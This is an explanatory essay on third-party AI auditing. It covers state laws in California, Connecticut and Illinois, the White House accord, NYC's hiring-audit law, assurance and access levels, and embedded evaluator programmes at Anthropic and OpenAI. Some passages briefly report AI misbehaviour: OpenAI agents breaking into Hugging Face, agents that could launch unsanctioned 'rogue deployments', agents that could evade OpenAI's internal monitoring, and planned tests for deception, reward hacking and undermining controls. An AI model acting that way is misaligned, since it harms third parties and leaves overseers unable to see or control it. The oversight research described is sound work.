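California's SB 813 began as a much stronger proposal. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. A later draft replaced this plan with a state commission. It also covered audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis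 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In August 2026 legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to write safety standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the cuts but still called a state framework for verification organisations premature. BSA has a stake too, because its members' products could face these assessments.

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a statute that sets out a procedure for choosing evaluators. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are independent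 of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of misleading reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The statute doesn't require an exam or a sample evaluation, although the agency could add one.

Kalkar and colleagues write that organisations wanting to become independent verification organisations (IVOs) must obtain their designation by 2028. But the deadline in the statute applies to the agency's preparations, so California may not have any designated IVOs by then. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards will be relevant evidence but won't decide the case.

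Summaries of this law can mislead. GovBuddy's summary, dated a week after the signing, still describes the abandoned commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary but also credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", which the law doesn't require anyone to carry out.

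The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to supply their contact details, any accreditations they hold, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. They must also explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate or valid. Nobody has to check whether the explanation is right before the auditor is registered, so by the ratio above, registration will be weak evidence of competence.

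The rules on conduct are stronger. Auditors can't assess their own work or assign an audit to someone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. They must state what they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from some of these duties. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

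AB 1405 is also narrower than its title suggests. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring how well a model writes software probably doesn't count, so most of the scores in the news could still come from unregistered evaluators.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for later audit requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

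The pilot in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) will run from October 2027 to March 2031 with at most five organisations. Under the Act, each applicant proposes its own risk standards, although Kalkar and colleagues describe them as set by the state. The applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk, and choose measurable targets. The department then approves or rejects the application. Two organisations could therefore verify similar models against different definitions of acceptable risk, and a buyer would have to look up which one applied.

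In return, a developer can use the verification as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage within the approved scope. It can't use the verification against enforcement by the state, and it loses the benefit if it misled the verifier. A material change to the model or its intended use triggers a reassessment.

The Act's rules on withdrawal are its best feature. The department can revoke an organisation's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the organisation claimed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious deficiency in the organisation's methods. This ties approval to track record, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence. But the department has to evaluate the pilot at the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, so the record will be short by then.

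Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of their published documents.

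Auditors will decide whether a developer "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower check, covering only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. A company that follows a mediocre framework might still get a good report, so a clean audit won't show that its models are safe.

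The law also doesn't specify who decides whether an auditor is competent. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The article appeared in a trade publication for accountants, who may want the work, but the complaint is fair. The generally accepted auditing standards that accountants developed for financial accounts have no settled test of whether a developer searched hard enough for dangerous capabilities.

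The survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which runs to October 2026, also covers smaller state measures and federal proposals. Virginia has asked its Technology and Science Commission whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful. Ohio's bill, introduced in December 2025, would offer a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if the organisation's methods became obsolete. This provision is sensible because even METR's task suite has fallen behind the strongest models.

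In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. It would protect these organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce do the licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and wouldn't override stronger state laws. Neither bill has passed.

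### The White House accord

The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. On 3 December the administration announced dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

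Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its December commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might approve controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which also comes from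 the audit industry, makes a similar case. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut, which is Akerlof's point from the seller's side.

Their interest is a reason to be wary of the remedy, especially if it would favour established audit firms over small research groups, but the gap they describe is real. A journalist who reads in January that all six companies have hired outside auditors will still have to ask who the auditors are and what they have agreed to examine.

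### Can anyone examine competence before the methods work?

Accreditation depends on the accreditor being able to recognise good work. The sceptics' evidence makes this doubtful for AI, as does the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

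Accredited experts can correctly follow a method that doesn't work, as happened in forensic science. For decades, board-certified dentists testified in American courts that bite marks matched particular suspects. In 2016 a presidential council of scientific advisers found that the technique lacked scientific validity. Kalkar and colleagues also distinguish between applying a method properly and having a method that supports the conclusion.

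Examiners could already test some AI evaluation skills. They could give every candidate the same 200 saved agent attempts, after specialists had agreed that 20 of them involved cheating. A candidate who found 18 would be better at spotting cheating than one who found five, as long as neither made many false accusations. Other exercises could ask candidates to calculate a margin of error or find a fault planted in a harness. These tests work because the examiner already knows the answers. Nobody knows the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or how much a model with a high biology score raises the risk of an attack, so an exam on those would mostly check whether candidates agreed with the examiners.

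Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose introducing the requirements in stages. At first, the designating body would check evaluators' technical expertise, knowledge of the area in which people use the AI system, and documented quality control. A small firm could meet the quality-control requirement with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations. Meanwhile, research institutes and standards bodies would study the evaluation methods. Once they validated a method, the designating body would make its use a condition of designation. Evaluators would have to disclose where no reliable method existed.

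Each designation would cover a defined type of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms couldn't automatically assess cyberattack skills. Following the PCAOB's example, the designating body would inspect a random selection of evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop an evaluator from taking new assignments and put its designation at risk. The designating body wouldn't run any evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its competitors.

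This seems the most workable version of the view, because it doesn't treat AI evaluation as a mature profession. Its weakness is that an organisation designated in the first stage for good staff and orderly paperwork would have the same title as one that qualified years later with validated methods, and few readers would notice the difference. The register could reduce this problem by listing when each evaluator was designated and what it had to demonstrate.

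Official recognition can also give people false confidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies designated by the US government gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues put much of the blame on the fact that banks paid for the ratings, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Many investors relied on these ratings, and the agencies' official status did not correct the problem.

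### What happened in New York City

New York City introduced compulsory AI audits without an established auditing profession to carry them out. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city doesn't license the auditors or test their competence.

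The auditor's main calculation is to divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

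The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found weak enforcement too. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The two studies show that accreditation couldn't have fixed the main problems, a loosely defined duty and a regulator that missed likely violations. Neither tested whether the bias auditors were competent, so they don't show that accreditation would have produced better audits. Compliance should be easier to see in Illinois, because its law applies to a small number of large developers, but the state could still end up with a full set of audit reports of unknown quality.

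### "Registered", "certified" and "accredited" today

"Registered" usually means somebody is on a list. No evaluator can yet be on California's list of AI auditors, because AB 1405 has only just passed, and the same is true of IVO designation under SB 813. When the register opens, a registration number will help a journalist find out what an auditor claims about its methods and who to complain to. California will print a notice beside the entries stating that registration is not an endorsement.

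The meaning of "certified" depends on whether a person, a company or a product holds the certificate. A certified person has probably passed an exam, perhaps in AI governance, which may not have involved running an evaluation. A company with a certified AI management system has satisfied an auditor about its procedures. For products, Desai describes a new offering that combines an accounting-style examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and includes quarterly technical tests. That is more informative than a single check, but a buyer would still need to know which tests the agent passed and whether the developer has changed it since. No recognised authority certifies frontier models as safe.

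"Accredited" should be the strongest of the three words, because it implies that a separate body has assessed the evaluator. But accreditation to audit management systems doesn't show that a firm can test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a firm may advertise that accreditation while selling such tests. A newcomer can ask the firm for the name of its accreditation body and the written scope of its accreditation, then check both on that body's website. If an evaluation falls outside the scope, the accreditation is no evidence that the firm did it well.

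## The view that trust should follow deep access to the company

Even a fully accredited evaluator can report only on what it has seen. A tester who queries a finished model over the internet can't tell whether the company left a bad result out of its report, skipped a safety check before release, or uses a more dangerous model internally. To check these things, an evaluator needs internal records, staff interviews and unreleased models, which only the company can provide.

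Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders should get deep, secure access to confidential information, use it to check companies' safety and security claims, and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors already work this way. Several of the paper's 48 authors are employed by evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the idea.

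### Why public information isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret, and that much of it would mean little to a non-specialist. The material companies publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a negative finding. A company could meet a strict reporting standard for every test it chose to publish and still leave readers unsure about both.

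Supporters of this view also warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. A model might pass every test while the company stores it so carelessly that a criminal could steal it. A model that never goes on sale can also do harm if the company's staff use it.

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

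Two METR projects show what access can add. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning traces. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards successful behaviour) when the testing began, a gap no public benchmark could have revealed.

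### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and mainly covers one system. Auditors query several versions of it, read its reasoning traces and switch off the filters that block certain requests. They also read an organisation chart and written statements from the company, and interview key staff. They can find dangerous skills that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They largely take the company's word for everything else, including how it trained the model and whether it has other models.

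At AAL-2, the moderate assurance level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence. They see samples of the training and testing logs, past incidents, and records of how the company decided to release the model. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that it followed its release procedure. This process can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the records they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

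AAL-3 gives high assurance. Auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and watch major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track the company's computing power. Suppose its chips could do 100 units of work in a quarter and the logs account for 97. A hidden training run could have used at most three, as long as the logs are accurate and the auditors know about all the chips. At this level, the auditors have to trust that their monitoring works and that at least one audit team is honest and competent.

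AAL-4, very high assurance, is for situations that call for even less trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect buildings at short notice and test samples of the hardware for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards. The auditors' conclusions should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat, though nobody could rule out a completely new method of evasion.

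Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They also said AAL-4 was not yet feasible, so those dates look optimistic.

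### One claim at each level

Suppose a company says that none of its AI systems can reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The first conclusion in this table is an example from Brundage and colleagues, and the others come from applying their descriptions of the levels to the same claim.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | How the company's claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
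| AAL-1 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that this system can do it | Better elicitation might bring out the skill, or another system might have it |
| AAL-2 | The company's own cyberattack tests gave the same results when repeated, and customers use the model that was tested | The company might have a system it didn't disclose |
| AAL-3 | No major model has shown the skill, and the computing records leave no room for a large hidden one | The company might have tampered with the monitoring |
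| AAL-4 | The same, even if the company tried to deceive the auditors | Someone might have invented an unknown way to cheat |

A journalist who reads that "independent auditors found no dangerous cyber capability" should find out which of these conclusions the auditors reached. The AAL-1 conclusion covers one system for a few weeks, while the company's claim covers everything it has built.

No assurance level makes up for a poor test, any more than full reporting or accreditation does.

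### What the EU Code means by "appropriate" access

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the Code allows three standards of appropriateness: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes". The Code doesn't explain what any of these means for an evaluator deciding which files to request.

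Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
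| AL3 | White-box: they see everything inside the model and can train it further | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The information could include details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. The time evaluators get with a model before release also varies, from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but may not be able to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

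Greater access can make a test more precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 40% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times will typically be off by about five percentage points. With grey-box access, the evaluator may be able to read the model's probability for each option after asking once. White-box access lets evaluators train the model a little further to see whether it then shows a skill it seemed to lack.

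This mapping is the researchers' own reading of the Code and has no legal force. The three standards also appear to be alternatives, so a developer might argue that black-box access is always appropriate, even for a much more capable model.

People could confuse access levels (AL) with assurance levels (AAL). An access level describes what an evaluator received, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the evaluator's conclusion deserves. An evaluator with three days of white-box access and no company records would know a lot about the model but very little about the company. The two proposals aren't fully independent, since Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both.

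### What worries the developers

Developers agree that the public can't see everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also thinks evaluators should have no shares in the company they assess.

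OpenAI published its own priorities in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing their findings. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much harder to justify for a finding that is only embarrassing.

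Charnock and colleagues set out the security risks in more detail. An evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model, and anyone who stole the evaluator's notes would learn how to get past the filters. Someone who assesses several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods to another. The probabilities that make a test more precise can also reveal trade secrets, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

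Other industries manage similar risks with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, staff vetting and logs of every file a visitor opens. Software can also let evaluators run certain analyses without having a copy of the model. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of access might therefore outweigh the risks. That is plausible for a few trusted teams working in the company's offices, but less obvious for dozens of evaluators, because each extra person with access could leak something.

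### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, with a plan to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that plan.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

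On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment under the arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and depth, but METR investigated one question instead of auditing the whole company.

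OpenAI's programme is newer and more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
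- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

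Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and considers the assessors well chosen. But he thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and he argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers agree. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

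Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). They have to ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve the staff who come. Transluce plans a deeper assessment in early 2027, but the two organisations haven't settled the details.

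The Transluce team was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. So the public can't yet judge what OpenAI's programme has found.

### From trusting the company to trusting the auditor

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of what readers gain from an auditor's access. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less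 than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic uses such figures to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

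In its longer assessment, METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can examine some of the evidence, including an index of benchmark scores that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. Specialists can argue over which figure is the better guide.

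METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders have only METR's interpretation.

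A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that auditors never report a problem that isn't there. If *m* is the share of real problems that still end in a clean report, then after reading a clean report the newcomer should believe:

P(hidden problem) = m ÷ (1 + m)

An auditor with little access might miss 70% of problems, so a clean report would lower the newcomer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 50% to 41%. A clean report from an auditor with deep access who misses only 20% would lower it to 17%. But if 30% of the problems that this second auditor finds never reach the public, then *m*, the total share of problems that go unreported, is 44%. The estimate then falls only to 31%, and more than half the benefit of the extra access is lost.

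Readers therefore still face Goldman's problem, and in one way it has become harder, because they can't compare METR's judgement of a secret document with anyone else's as they could compare two published scores for the same model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such opaque judgement. She points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If only a few people see the evidence, other researchers can't use it to develop those methods.

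This seems right about questions of interpretation, such as how dangerous a model is, but it applies much less to questions of fact. An auditor can find out whether OpenAI was monitoring its training runs without a mature science, and readers can understand the answer without seeing the confidential logs.

### Saying what the auditor couldn't see

Supporters of access reply that auditors can be open about the limits of their work even when they can't publish the evidence. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It gives readers something to check that is exoteric in Goldman's sense, because a layperson can understand that a company refused to hand over a document even if they couldn't judge its contents.

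The simplest step is for reviewers to state the scope of their work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and was "relatively lightweight". A newspaper that described it as METR's investigation of Anthropic would claim far more for the review than the reviewers did.

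For the November assessment, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce has promised to report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Transluce asks for the transcripts of a training run and OpenAI refuses, readers will know that a reassuring conclusion doesn't cover that run.

Interviews need a separate rule, because an employee's remark is hard for others to check. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

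An auditor can also judge a company's conclusion separately from its evidence. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since, including METR's own tests. It found the report's argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A policymaker who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed this criticism.

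These statements still have gaps. METR says it can't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the ones that matter most. No auditor can list a document or training run it never learned about, so the lower assurance levels can't rule out deliberate concealment.

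The best remedy would be for a second, independent body to read the full evidence. Brundage and colleagues include this at AAL-3, where an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare them with the public version, but it is part of the organisation under assessment. Outsiders would have better grounds for trust if a government institute or a rival evaluator also read the unredacted findings and said publicly whether the public version was fair.

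## Whether money and permission bend what evaluators find

On 1 September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. It then drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

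METR put these terms at the top of the page, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's edits changed a finding. But a reader who checked only who had paid would have concluded that Anthropic had no influence. A developer can influence an outside evaluator by paying it, by choosing it over others, by granting or withdrawing access, and by controlling what it publishes.

### What readers can find out

Payment is usually the easiest of these to trace. Evaluators may receive fees, grants, shares or free use of a company's models, and many list their funders on their websites. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting on audits, has fields for compensation, incentives and conflicts of interest. If a report omits these details, a reader can search for announcements of investments and partnerships. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. But one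 of its evaluators, Accenture, formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies use Claude. That partnership could be worth far more to Accenture than any fee for an evaluation.

An evaluator's ownership can also change after it has built its reputation. In early 2025 the data company Scale AI announced it would be the first independent evaluator to work with the US AI Safety Institute. A few months later Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale.

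It is harder to find out how a company selected its evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. A company can get favourable results from an honest evaluator by hiring one that uses gentler tests or specialises in a risk where the model does well. *Audit Cards* calls for a description of the selection process, but few reports contain one. A journalist can at least compare the outside testers named in a company's last few model reports and ask why a name has disappeared.

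Controlling access gives a developer influence over evaluators even if it never threatens them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) cite Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control once awarded, but free credits from an AI company as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. A good report states what access the evaluator had and for how long, but readers can't tell from it whether the evaluator softened the wording to protect future access.

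Publication rights vary even between reports by the same evaluator about the same company:

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes, same conclusions |
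| Assessment of research speed, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October terms gave Anthropic the most power because they let it veto the review. If it had done so, readers might never have known the review existed. Anthropic redacted far more text from the November report, but METR had the right to tell readers that text had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the October review, had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its newer arrangements, and they expected different terms in future.

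Evaluators can limit a developer's review of their reports to confidentiality. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but it keeps control of the analysis and writing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses contracts for evaluators working inside companies, warns that a developer with too much power over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment before anyone drafts a report.

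The right to keep results private can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Under Scale's arrangement with the US institute, developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results. Suppose a model has a real problem that each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing. If a company hires five evaluators who work independently, the chance that at least one gives it a clean report is:

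1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A company can commission several evaluations and publish only one. Readers should therefore ask how many it commissioned, as well as who did the one it published.

### AEF-1

*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025), by Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, is the main attempt to set common rules for these relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it. Its conditions apply to each evaluation separately, so an evaluator could meet them on one project and fall short on the next. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their findings.

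The conditions cover the following:

- **Access.** At a minimum, evaluators can put their own questions freely to the system. Ideally they can also examine the model's internal workings.
- **Resources.** They have enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to do the work thoroughly.
- **Freedom of analysis.** They decide the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
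- **Transparency.** They explain their methods and disclose potential conflicts of interest.
- **Control.** The developer doesn't control the evaluator's organisation or finances.

AEF-1 also requires anyone who directly holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, to withdraw from the work. This is stricter than requiring disclosure, and sensible, because a reader can't judge how much a disclosed shareholding affected someone's conclusions.

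The rules on other ties are looser. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the checklist question covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

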